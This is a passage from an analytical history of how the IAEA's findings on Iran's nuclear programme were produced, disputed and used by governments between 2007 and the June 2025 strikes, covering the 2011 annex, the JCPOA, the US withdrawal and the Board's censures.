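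The staff also cited stronger evidence, including an Iranian document on casting and machining enriched uranium into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. They pointed as well to the IAEA's unanswered questions about high explosives and the design of a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries a warhead. These questions later mattered much more than the level of enrichment at Natanz in 2006.

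### The American estimate of 2007

In 2006 American intelligence agencies still held that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. But in December 2007 they published the key judgements of a new National Intelligence Estimate. They now judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by the middle of 2007. By "programme" they meant designing a weapon and any secret conversion or enrichment of uranium, not the declared enrichment at Natanz. They also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb.

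President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran claimed a victory. The IAEA said that the estimate agreed with its own repeated statements that it had no concrete evidence of an ongoing weapons programme. Both cited only the part that suited them. The American agencies had also concluded that Iran had a weapons programme before the halt. If the agencies were right, Bolton was correct in November 2003 that Iran had been trying to build a bomb, although Iran was stopping that effort at about the time he spoke. ElBaradei's statement still accurately reported what inspectors had found, but they had missed the programme, or at least had not yet seen anything that connected the hidden uranium to it.

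Israeli officials disputed the estimate and said that Iran had probably resumed the work. The estimate made a military attack harder to justify in Washington, but President Bush insisted that Iran remained dangerous because it was still learning to enrich uranium.

### The annex of November 2011

The IAEA's information about weapons work came largely from other governments. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described work on explosives, a missile re-entry vehicle and a small uranium conversion plant. Iran called them forgeries. By 2011 the IAEA had more than a thousand pages of such material and further information from over ten countries. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat who had succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, published the agency's analysis in an annex to his report of 8 November 2011.

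The IAEA found the information "overall, credible". It wrote that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device", that these had formed a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some might still be continuing. The activities included work on fast-acting detonators, computer models of an exploding core, and preparations for fitting a nuclear warhead to the Shahab-3 missile. According to the information, Iran had also built a large steel chamber for explosives tests at its Parchin military base in 2000. In such tests, engineers can compress a stand-in for a bomb's core and measure how evenly it collapses.

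Britain, France and the United States took the annex as confirmation of their suspicions. Less than two weeks later Britain cited the report when it cut its financial sector's links with all Iranian banks. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the IAEA had corroborated the view that Iran was developing nuclear weapons. This overstated the report, because most of the agency's information concerned the years before 2004. American officials were more careful, and told reporters that the IAEA did not claim Iran had resumed a full-scale weapons programme. The annex was broadly consistent with their own 2007 estimate.

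Iran's envoy in Vienna, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the report politically motivated. The Russian foreign ministry complained that Amano had assembled known facts and given them a political slant, and compared the affair to Iraq. Russia still voted for the Board's resolution of 18 November, in which members expressed "deep and increasing concern". The vote was 32 to two, with Cuba and Ecuador against and Indonesia abstaining. Members had left out any new referral or deadline, so Russia could criticise the report and support the resolution with little inconsistency.

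Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, made the most detailed criticism. In articles and interviews over the following months, he argued that much of the information was old and that the agency could not establish where some of it came from. He found only three indications that weapons work had continued after 2004, two of which rested on information from unnamed countries. He thought the third might relate to a document ElBaradei had refused to rely on in 2009 because it had no date, markings or known source. He reminded readers of the forged Niger papers. He also doubted that the Parchin chamber suited the tests the IAEA had described.

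The IAEA defended the information as consistent. Different sources matched on technical details, people, organisations and dates, and some of the information had come from Iran or from the agency's own inquiries. Its staff had also interviewed a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran its centrifuge technology. This consistency is a serious reply to a charge of forgery, because a forger would have had to make the papers agree with facts that only the inspectors knew.

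Agreement between sources is less convincing for the material that came only from governments, because ten countries that hand over similar information may have ten separate sources or may be sharing one. The IAEA could judge this only if the governments told it how they had obtained the information, and intelligence services seldom do. It could not easily test the documents against genuine ones, as it had with the Niger papers, because it had few authentic records of a secret Iranian programme. Some governments also barred it from giving Iran copies, so it was asking Iran to rebut documents that Iranian officials could not properly examine.

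Refusing intelligence from governments altogether would have been worse. Design work may leave no nuclear traces, so the IAEA would have had little chance of discovering Iran's design work without that intelligence. Kelley's criticism was therefore a good reason to grade the evidence by source and to give little weight to the claims about work after 2004, but a weaker reason to doubt that the earlier programme had existed.

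### "Solidly in the U.S. court"

Iran had accused Amano of bias before the annex appeared. In IRNA's *Soltanieh*, published in September 2010, Iran's envoy complained that Amano had left out facts his predecessor had reported, and said he hoped this was a drafting mistake rather than "a new political approach". Later that year The Guardian published an American diplomatic cable that made a political approach look more likely.

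In the cable, written in October 2009, the US mission in Vienna described a conversation with Amano shortly before he took office. He told the ambassador that he would have to make some concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be independent. But the diplomats wrote that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme.

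Amano's reported assurance to the Americans was damaging, because the head of an impartial agency should not privately tell one party to a dispute that he is on its side. The account is an American summary rather than Amano's own words, and it may exaggerate, since diplomats like to report success to their capitals. But a government in Iran's position could not be expected to give that much weight.

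The cable does not show that anyone changed the evidence in the annex, which came out two years later. IAEA staff had already drafted a similar analysis under ElBaradei, and the Associated Press reported its contents in September 2009. ElBaradei had declined to publish it because he doubted that the agency could authenticate the intelligence, and French and Israeli officials accused him of suppressing it. Amano had much of the same material and chose to publish. His sympathy for Washington may well have influenced that decision, but it has no bearing on whether Iranian engineers tested detonators.

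Replacing Amano would not have ended Iran's objections either, since Tehran had also complained about ElBaradei in 2003, when nobody in Washington thought he was on the American side. By September 2013, Iran's complaints about Amano's reports had grown into a twenty-page letter. *Iran's Ill-Tempered Letter to the IAEA* (Henderson, 2013) described it as "vitriolic" and "littered with exclamation points".

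### The final assessment

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a timetable for answering the remaining questions about weapons work, on the same day it concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers. Amano delivered his final assessment on 2 December, with a different conclusion for each of three periods.

| Period | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|
| Before the end of 2003 | Iran carried out a range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, as a coordinated effort |
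| After 2003, up to 2009 | Some activities took place, but they were not part of a coordinated effort |
| After 2009 | The IAEA had no credible indications of such activities |

The IAEA added that Iran's work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills and capabilities. It also found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with this work.

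Iranian officials could therefore say that inspectors had found no diverted material, no finished weapon design and no sign of weapons work for the past six years. They had to leave out the first row of the table, and Iran continued to deny that it had ever had a weapons programme. Critics of Iran, including the Israeli government, cited that row as proof that Tehran had lied for more than a decade. They could also point out that some work had continued after 2003, although the IAEA had found no coordination in it.

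The critics also questioned how well the IAEA had been able to inspect. Inspectors had asked to visit the Parchin building in early 2012, and satellite images then showed Iran demolishing structures, moving earth and altering the building. When Amano entered it in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives. The IAEA reported that its information, including sample analysis, did not support this, and that Iran's alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened. The lack of credible indications was therefore weaker evidence about Parchin than about sites that Iran had not altered before inspectors arrived.

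Kelley and other doubters could also claim some support. In 2011 the IAEA had written that weapons work might still be going on, but it now had no credible indications of any after 2009. However, it kept its main conclusion about the years before 2004, which Iran most wanted it to withdraw.

On 15 December the Board adopted by consensus a resolution, drafted by the six powers, that closed its consideration of the matter. Iran could not receive the deal's sanctions relief until the IAEA had completed this process. The United States had spent years demanding that Iran explain its past, but Secretary of State John Kerry had said in June that Washington was "not fixated" on making Iran account for it and that the Americans already knew what Iran had done.

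## Why did findings of compliance not preserve the 2015 nuclear deal?

On 16 January 2016, a month after the Board closed its file on Iran's past weapons work, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out the first steps of its deal with the six powers. Iran had given up 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and the core of its reactor at Arak, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their main nuclear sanctions. Less than two and a half years later, President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was meeting its commitments.

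### What the IAEA verified

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), went well beyond the NPT, and its limits were due to expire at different times. The limits in the table come from the text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), and the findings come from the IAEA's first quarterly report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

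| Limit | Duration | Finding in February 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz | 10 years | 5,060 installed |
| No enrichment above 3.67% | 15 years | None above 3.67% |
| At most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level | 15 years | Never above 300 kg |
| No enrichment or nuclear material at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years | None |
| No build-up of heavy water | 15 years | 130.9 tonnes on 17 February, below 130 a week later |
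| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge rotors | 20 years | All declared rotors under monitoring |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Monitoring permitted |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again and to do no work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device.

The IAEA did not call Iran compliant anywhere in that first report. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, the agency's job was to report facts, and each government decided for itself whether they amounted to compliance. Yukiya Amano, the Director General, came closest to an overall verdict in his speeches. In March 2018 he told the Board that Iran was "implementing its nuclear-related commitments" and that the deal's failure would be "a great loss for nuclear verification and for multilateralism", according to the IAEA. He was well placed to judge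 the loss to verification, but a critic could fairly object that judging the loss to multilateralism was not part of his inspectors' job.

Supporters of the deal slightly overstated the findings. Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief, said that the IAEA had published ten reports "certifying that Iran has fully complied with its commitments" (Lazaroff, 2018, *Nuclear watchdog*). Two of those reports recorded more heavy water than the deal allowed. The IAEA also had not drawn the broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, because it had only resumed its search for undeclared material under the Additional Protocol in 2016.

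### A tenth of a tonne

Heavy water mattered because reactors that use it can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. The first excess was 0.9 tonnes, and Iran shipped out 20 tonnes within a week. The second was smaller but harder to excuse, because Iran had kept producing for two weeks after reaching the limit. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* says that inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes, the limit, on 25 October 2016. Amano raised his concern with Iran's nuclear chief on 2 November, and by 8 November the stock was 130.1 tonnes.

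Whether 130 tonnes was a strict limit is debatable. AFP's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* reports that the deal put Iran's "needs" at 130 tonnes and required it to make any excess "available for export". Iran could therefore claim that heavy water awaiting a buyer broke no rule. Amano sidestepped the legal question and told the Board that Iran should avoid such situations to maintain international confidence. Iran had no working reactor that could have used the extra 100 kg to make plutonium, and it again shipped out enough to return below the limit. The episode is better evidence that Iran was willing to test the rules than that it was trying to build a bomb.

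### The American case for leaving

An American law required the president to tell Congress every 90 days whether Iran was keeping the deal and whether suspending sanctions was still justified. Trump certified both points in April and July 2017, according to Axios' *Trump decertifies the Iran nuclear deal, issues new sanctions*, but refused to do so on 13 October.

In his speech that day, Trump accused Iran of "multiple violations". His first example was that Iran had twice exceeded the limit on heavy water, but he did not mention that it had corrected the excess both times, as his own State Department had reported in April. Two days later, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson was asked whether Iran was in technical compliance or had committed violations. He replied that "the answer is really both", since Iran had remedied the violations in the time the deal allowed (interview collected in The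 Iran Primer's *Trump Speech on Iran*).

Trump also said that Iran had intimidated inspectors into not using their full powers, and that Iranian officials had vowed to keep them off military sites. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, issued the same day, said the agency had "had access to all locations it needed to visit". The Arms Control Association's *Trump's "Decertification" Decision Sets Washington Up to Violate the Nuclear Deal* took this as an answer to the charge of intimidation. It was only a partial answer, because intimidated inspectors might decide that they needed to visit fewer places. The Congressional Research Service found that the IAEA's public reports mentioned no requests to enter a military site under the deal's special access procedure. Trump therefore had no refusal to cite, and there was no public example of the procedure working for the deal's defenders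 to use in reply.

The rest of his case did not depend on anything inspectors could find. He objected that the main limits would expire, so that Iran could eventually "sprint" towards a weapon, and that the deal did not cover missiles. He also objected that Iran was arming Hezbollah and fighting for the Assad regime in Syria. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, acknowledged that the Secretary-General's reports always noted the IAEA's findings that Iran was implementing the deal. But she told the Security Council that the deal was too narrow a test, and urged members to judge Iran on all its "aggressive, destabilizing, and unlawful behavior".

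Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018), he said the deal was so badly negotiated that "even if Iran fully complies", the country could be on the verge of breakout in a short time. Breakout is the production of enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. He did not mention the IAEA. The next day Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, again confirmed that Iran was implementing its commitments.

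### Overridden or beside the point?

Trump had little need to dispute Amano's findings when he left the deal in May 2018, whereas Cheney in 2003 had believed that ElBaradei was wrong. The IAEA had established whether Iran was keeping the limits, and Trump's complaint was that the limits were too weak and expired too soon. A government can accept every measurement in ten reports and still think it signed a bad deal, so most of what Trump did was not quite "overriding" the IAEA. The word better fits his complaint about detection. He said that the deal lacked adequate means to catch cheating, and if that was true, the ten clean reports were weaker evidence of compliance than they appeared.

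Nothing in the deal stopped President Trump from leaving it. The lifting of sanctions in January 2016 depended on the IAEA's verification, but after that no finding obliged any party to stay. American law further reduced the weight of the findings, because it required the president to judge whether the bargain was proportionate, which inspectors could not do for him.

The European governments read the same reports as a reason to keep the deal. They shared many of the American worries about Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, but wanted to deal with those separately, as the West had done with the Soviet Union, and keep the nuclear gains in the meantime. When CBS News put this view to Tillerson and asked why the Europeans were wrong, he said, "Well, they're not wrong." The German foreign minister worried that if other countries saw such agreements destroyed, they would consider acquiring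 nuclear weapons.

The expiry dates were Trump's best argument, since a ceiling on enrichment that ends after 15 years only postpones the problem. But in 2018 the first important restrictions still had more than five years to run (Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* puts their first relaxation in October 2023), and the 3.67% ceiling on enrichment would have lasted until about 2031. Trump expected renewed sanctions to force Iran into a better agreement before it could take advantage of being free of the limits. Iran enriched uranium beyond 3.67% in 2019 and had made no such agreement by the end of 2024.

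For over a year after the United States withdrew from the deal, every official report from the UN, the EU, the IAEA and the remaining parties indicated that Iran was meeting its obligations. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits, citing a clause that treated renewed sanctions as grounds for it to stop performing "in whole or in part". Britain, France and Germany rejected this reading, but the American State Department told the Congressional Research Service that month that the deal's terms did allow Iran to stop.

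### The archive

A week before he withdrew from the deal, Trump got what he called "definitive proof" that Iran had lied when it said its nuclear programme was peaceful. It came from files that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had stolen from a Tehran warehouse. Its agents broke in on the night of 31 January 2018 and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, according to a monograph by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington group that opposed the deal. American and British intelligence officials judged the files genuine. On 30 April, Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on television as the records of Project Amad, a nuclear weapons programme that had run from 1999 to 2003.

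The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by repeating its 2015 assessment of Iran's past weapons work, without mentioning Netanyahu or the files. It added that it evaluates all relevant information but does not discuss it in public. Mogherini said Netanyahu's claims did not "put into question" Iran's compliance, according to AFP's *'No credible indications' of Iran nuclear weapons programme after 2009* (2018).

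She was right on the narrow point. The files described work that the IAEA had already reported, and, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, the deal had not required Iran to destroy its records. The files did disprove Iran's claim that it had never had a weapons programme. Netanyahu argued that a government which hides such papers in a vault means to use them again. That suspicion is reasonable, but it concerns intentions, and a government that only wanted the option of using the papers would also have reason to keep them.

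The archive remained important because it gave inspectors places to look. In September 2018 Netanyahu named one of them, a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran, and inspectors took samples there early in 2019.

### Old particles and missing material

The samples came from a place Iran had never declared, and they contained particles of processed uranium. By 2020 the IAEA had questions about three such locations. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano in December 2019, said the traces meant there might be nuclear material outside international supervision, of which "we know not the origin or the intent".

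The suspected work still mattered, even though most of it dated from before 2003. If Iran had used undeclared uranium at these places, the uranium or the contaminated equipment was still somewhere, and the IAEA did not know where. Until Iran explained where it was, the agency could not confirm that Iran's declaration was complete. These questions arose under the safeguards agreement, which bound Iran regardless of what happened to the deal.

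The Board passed five resolutions on the subject in as many years.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 | Let inspectors into two of the sites |
| June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Had the IAEA remove the monitoring equipment it had installed for the deal |
| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Began enriching to 60% at Fordow |
| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Installed more centrifuges at Fordow |
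| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Announced that it would start up more advanced centrifuges |

Russia and China voted against all five resolutions. Support fell by more than a third after June 2022, although part of the fall may reflect changes in the Board's membership. In a statement before the June 2024 vote, printed in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), Iran and seven allies, including Russia and China, complained that the sponsors were provoking a confrontation weeks after Iran's president died in a helicopter crash. They said the Secretariat and Iran should settle such matters through routine cooperation, which by then had settled the questions about one of three sites.

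### How the evidence shrank

The first censure produced access, so pressure did not always backfire. The first large loss of access followed an assassination rather than a censure. After Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons work, was killed in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law restricting inspections. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures. Grossi negotiated a stopgap under which cameras would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings until the parties restored the deal. He said at the time that this did not replace what the agency had before.

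Iran responded to the June 2022 resolution by having the IAEA remove all the equipment it had installed for the deal. The agency's cameras did not return to the workshops that make centrifuge parts until May 2023. Inspectors had lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where things are. Suppose a workshop can make 100 rotors a month. In eleven months without a camera, it could make 1,100 rotors that no inspector has counted. If Iran then declared 700, inspectors could not check the figure, and the other 400 might have been scrapped or installed in a hidden plant. In September 2023 Grossi reported that the agency could not restore this record for the items the deal had restricted, and that even a new baseline would be very hard to establish.

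That same month, Iran retaliated for Western governments' criticism at a Board meeting by barring several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Iran was entitled to refuse them, but Grossi said that the way it had done so "directly and severely" affected his agency's work. The Board then included the barring of inspectors among its complaints in the June 2024 resolution.

Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, so they could weigh Iran's uranium and measure its enrichment. In May 2024, according to The Iran Primer, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for three weapons if it enriched the material further. The IAEA knew a good deal about the stockpile but much less about how many centrifuges Iran could use to enrich it, or where they were.

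The exchange was a poor one for the Board because the removed cameras had monitored the machines Iran was currently building, while the Board's main questions concerned particles that inspectors had already collected from old sites. But dropping a legal question whenever Iran threatened to reduce access would have taught Iran that threats work, and the missing uranium would have remained unaccounted for. Pressure also sometimes brought concessions. In March 2023, four months after a censure, Iran promised more monitoring, and it later let the IAEA install instruments at Fordow and Natanz to track enrichment levels, though progress stopped within months.

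Laura Holgate, the American ambassador to the IAEA, complained in June 2024 that Iran had "repeatedly responded" to resolutions by the agency's Board "with escalation instead of cooperation". She still supported another resolution, provided it was part of a broader strategy. Iran had accepted intrusive monitoring in return for sanctions relief, but since 2018 the Board had had no comparable reward to offer.

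Kataeb's *IAEA Board Censures Iran for Failing to Cooperate with Nuclear Watchdog* reported that Britain, France and Germany put forward the fifth resolution in November 2024, with American support and Trump about to return to office. In it the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of possible undeclared material in Iran, and that assessment became the basis for the Board's non-compliance finding in June 2025. Grossi had less access when writing it than Amano had in 2018.

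## How were the agency's findings used around the June 2025 attacks on Iran?

The assessment the Board had requested in November 2024 reached member governments on 31 May 2025. The United States and Iran had been negotiating since 12 April, with Oman as mediator, and Trump had indicated that he would use force if the talks failed. The Omani foreign minister said the fifth round had brought "some but not conclusive progress" (Fortune, 2025). Two weeks after the assessment, Israel was bombing Iran, and the Israeli and Iranian governments were both quoting the IAEA.

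### The assessment of 31 May

Most of the evidence against Iran concerned the past. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the IAEA concluded that three locations were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material.

Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) gives the details. The IAEA believed that in 2003 Iran carried out four explosive tests at a site called Marivan, using full-scale versions of the system that compresses a bomb's core. Iran also planned a "cold test" there, in which engineers would set off a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA did not know whether that test took place. At Lavisan-Shian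 in Tehran, Iran used some of about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal to make small neutron sources for starting the chain reaction. Inspectors could not tell whether the missing metal had been used in experiments, added to declared stocks or hidden.

Some of the misconduct was recent. Iran had given false explanations and cleaned up sites that inspectors wanted to see. It had also obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. And it still refused to give early notice of new nuclear plants, although it had agreed to do so in 2003.

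In 2025, the IAEA wrote that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured weapons programme in Iran. It also noted statements by Iran's leaders that using nuclear weapons was incompatible with Islamic law, and claims by former senior officials that the country had everything it needed to build a nuclear weapon.

How reassuring this was depends on the word "structured". Albright and colleagues thought it misleading because they believed Iran's weapons work had continued after 2003 on a smaller, better hidden scale. Inspectors could see no sign of another Project Amad and still miss a few physicists working on computers. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* gave the agency's statement more weight and noted that American intelligence agreed with it. Albright and colleagues urged the Board to refer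 Iran to the Security Council, while the Arms Control Association warned that even a justified censure could wreck the talks and raise the risk of conflict.

On the day the assessment came out, Netanyahu's office called it "grave and unequivocal" and said it showed that Iran was "totally determined to complete its nuclear weapons program", according to Israel National News. However, the IAEA had reported no credible sign that Iran was currently building a weapon.

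Iran answered on 3 June in a long note, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran cited the "no credible indications" sentence and argued that the absence of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the programme. Khatami made the same mistake in 2003, when he took a finding of no evidence as proof of innocence. Iran also pointed out that of the 682 inspections the IAEA made in 2024 in countries without an Additional Protocol in force, 493 were in Iran. These figures show how closely inspectors watched Iran's declared plants, but the Board had asked about undeclared material.

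Two of Iran's other objections deserve more attention. One was that the Board had ended its inquiry into past weapons work in December 2015. The Arms Control Association was right to find this unconvincing, because ending that inquiry did not release Iran from its duty to account for its uranium. The other was that much of the evidence came from Israel, which had killed Iranian nuclear scientists and was threatening to attack. That is a good reason to distrust Israeli photographs and documents. But IAEA inspectors had collected the uranium particles themselves, and Iran could explain the particles only by alleging that saboteurs had planted them.

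### The vote of 12 June

Grossi presented the assessment to the Board on 9 June. In his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, he repeated the conclusions about Iran's past, said he could not assure the Board that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, and urged Washington and Tehran to reach an agreement. He did not mention that the IAEA had no credible indications of a current weapons programme.

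Three days later the Board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material. The resolution's sponsors left out the same sentence that Grossi had.

The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could not rule out diversion while uranium from the 1990s was missing, but the Board did not find that diversion had occurred. Iran's safeguards agreement allows the Board to report the country to the Security Council when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board postponed the referral and declared its support for the American talks with Iran.

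Iran announced the same day that it would open another enrichment plant and produce more enriched uranium. Negotiators were due to meet again in Oman on 15 June.

### Which lines Israel quoted

Israel attacked early on 13 June. Israel Hayom's *Netanyahu's historic words* (2025) prints the prime minister's address, which did not mention the IAEA. He said Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, which fits the agency's count of more than 400 kg. He then said that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented "steps to weaponize" the uranium and might have a bomb within a year or even a few months. This second claim was the reason for attacking at once, and the IAEA's findings did not support it.

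Israeli diplomats used the agency's findings more. In a letter to the Security Council, they cited "reliable intelligence" that Iran had sped up secret work on weapons, then cited the Board's decision. A few days into the war, Israel's ambassador in Geneva, Daniel Meron, told the Conference on Disarmament in *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron at the plenary* that the IAEA had reported that Iran used undeclared nuclear material at different sites. He did not say that this had happened more than twenty years earlier. He then quoted the Board on Iran's non-compliance and on the agency's inability to verify that there had been no diversion.

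The table shows what became of three conclusions from the May assessment in the hands of four speakers.

| Conclusion | Iran, 3 June | Grossi, 9 June | Board, 12 June | Meron, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared programme until the early 2000s | Quoted, then denied | Included | Included | Mentioned the material without the date |
| "No credible indications" of a current programme | Cited | Left out | Left out | Left out |
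| No assurance that the programme is exclusively peaceful | Left out | Included | Included | Quoted the Board's finding on diversion instead |

Meron's omission is the least surprising, because he was making a case for war. It is also the most serious, because the sentence he left out was about the activity that Israel said had forced it to act.

On 17 June, the fifth day of the war, Grossi told CNN that the agency did not have "any proof of a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon", as quoted in *IAEA Chief Says There's 'No Proof' Iran Working Toward a Nuclear Bomb*. In another interview, carried in Fox News' *IAEA chief on alarming state of Iran's nuclear program*, he said that Iran had enough material for several warheads but that "this should not be equated with a nuclear weapon".

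Opponents of the war then exaggerated Grossi's words in the other direction. Defensemirror.com's *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons* (2025) presented his CNN interview as a challenge to the IAEA's own report, although he was repeating what the agency had written on 31 May. When he told Sky News that the IAEA "could not affirm" a systematic effort, Ukrainian News reported this under the headline *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons*. Grossi had not expressed disbelief, and he had allowed that Iran might be hiding something from inspectors, as Truthout acknowledged in an article critical of Israel.

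Israel could have known about such work when the IAEA did not, since an intelligence service with agents in Tehran might detect weapon design better than inspectors can. But the Israeli government published no evidence detailed enough for outsiders to check, and the United States, its closest ally, had reached a different judgement.

### "I don't care what she said"

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee on 25 March 2025 that American agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

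When a reporter reminded Trump of this testimony on 17 June, he replied, "I don't care what she said," and claimed that Iran was very close to having a weapon. Three days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then accused the media of taking her testimony out of context and wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. Her two statements are compatible, since her testimony concerned what Iran had decided and her later statement concerned what it could do. But by stressing what Iran could do, she gave the president a way to cite her without accepting her testimony.

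American aircraft and submarines struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025) described the strikes as collective self-defence against the threat that Iran's nuclear programme posed to Israel and to international peace. In a reply circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran called the claim "legally unfounded".

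Trump's treatment of Gabbard makes it hard to blame distrust of international bodies for how the IAEA's findings were received. She worked for him, and her agencies had sources that inspectors lack. Trump disputed her assessment and overrode it, as Cheney had done with ElBaradei's. Netanyahu said in his address that Trump had insisted Iran could have no enrichment programme at all. Iran plainly had one, so by that standard it didn't matter whether anyone had ordered a bomb.

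### The charge of complicity

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baqaei, said Grossi's interviews had come too late. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he accused Grossi of hiding the truth in the May report, which Israel had used as a pretext, and of making the IAEA an accomplice in an unjust war.

Grossi had not hidden the sentence. It was in the assessment, and Iran cited it in the note that the agency sent to all its members ten days before the attack. Baqaei would have had a stronger case if he had argued that Grossi gave the sentence too little prominence. The full assessment remained confidential until the Board released it on 12 June. Grossi's speech and the Board's resolution were short and public, but neither mentioned that inspectors saw no sign of a current weapons programme. Grossi knew that Israel was threatening to attack, and including the sentence in his speech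 would have done him no harm.

Iran could also point to the timing, since the bombing began within a day of the Board's vote. But the Board, not Grossi, had set the deadline for his report. Its November 2024 resolution, quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), required the report by spring 2025. If anyone arranged the timing, it was the American and European governments that sponsored that resolution.

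In another letter, circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran complained that Grossi's statement to the Board on 16 June neither named Israel nor condemned the strikes on sites under safeguards. Grossi had said on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and had recalled a General Conference resolution that treats such attacks as violations of the UN Charter, but he had not applied this principle to Israel by name.

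He had been just as reluctant to name other attackers. In a speech on 9 June he described a drone strike that had badly damaged the shelter over the Chornobyl reactor, but he didn't say whose drone it was, although Ukraine blamed Russia. An official who needs access to both sides of a war has reasons to be this cautious. But Iranians, whose nuclear plants were being attacked, could reasonably ask why the agency had been more direct about Iran's failures than about Israel's bombing.

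In the interview that Okaz reported, Grossi answered that nobody could use the agency's evidence as a pretext for military action, and that such action was a political decision unrelated to its reports. He was right about the agency's authority, since no IAEA finding permits an attack. But his answer doesn't fully describe what happened, because Israel had cited the Board's decision to the Security Council. His earlier statements are a better defence. In the days before the attack, he warned that an Israeli strike might drive Iran towards a bomb, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear chief says Israeli strike may push Iran toward the bomb*, and he told the Board that diplomacy was the only way forward.

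### What the findings can have caused

Israel had planned the attack months before the May assessment. Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally meant to strike at the end of April 2025. The New York Times reported in April that Trump had declined to support an Israeli strike planned for May because he wanted to negotiate first.

The last preparations were also under way before the Board voted. On 11 June Trump said he was moving American personnel out of the region because it might become dangerous. According to Iran International on 12 June, a senior Iranian official told Reuters that a friendly government had warned Tehran of a possible Israeli strike. Axios' *Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure* (2025) described Israel that day as preparing for potential strikes. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement,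 and on 13 June he said it was day 61. The Board's regular June meeting happened to fall in the same week.

The finding therefore did not cause the decision to prepare an attack, and Israel would probably have gone ahead without it. Israel may have waited a day or two for the vote, though no public evidence confirms this. The finding gave Israeli diplomats an official decision to quote alongside intelligence that nobody else could check. That probably made it easier for friendly governments to support Israel or stay quiet, but nobody can measure by how much.

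Iran also leaves its own role out of this charge. The Board could quote a long list of failures because Iran had spent six years withholding credible answers about uranium at old sites. If Grossi had suppressed those findings because Israel might misuse them, he would have been making a political judgement, which is what Iran accused him of.

### "Obliterated"

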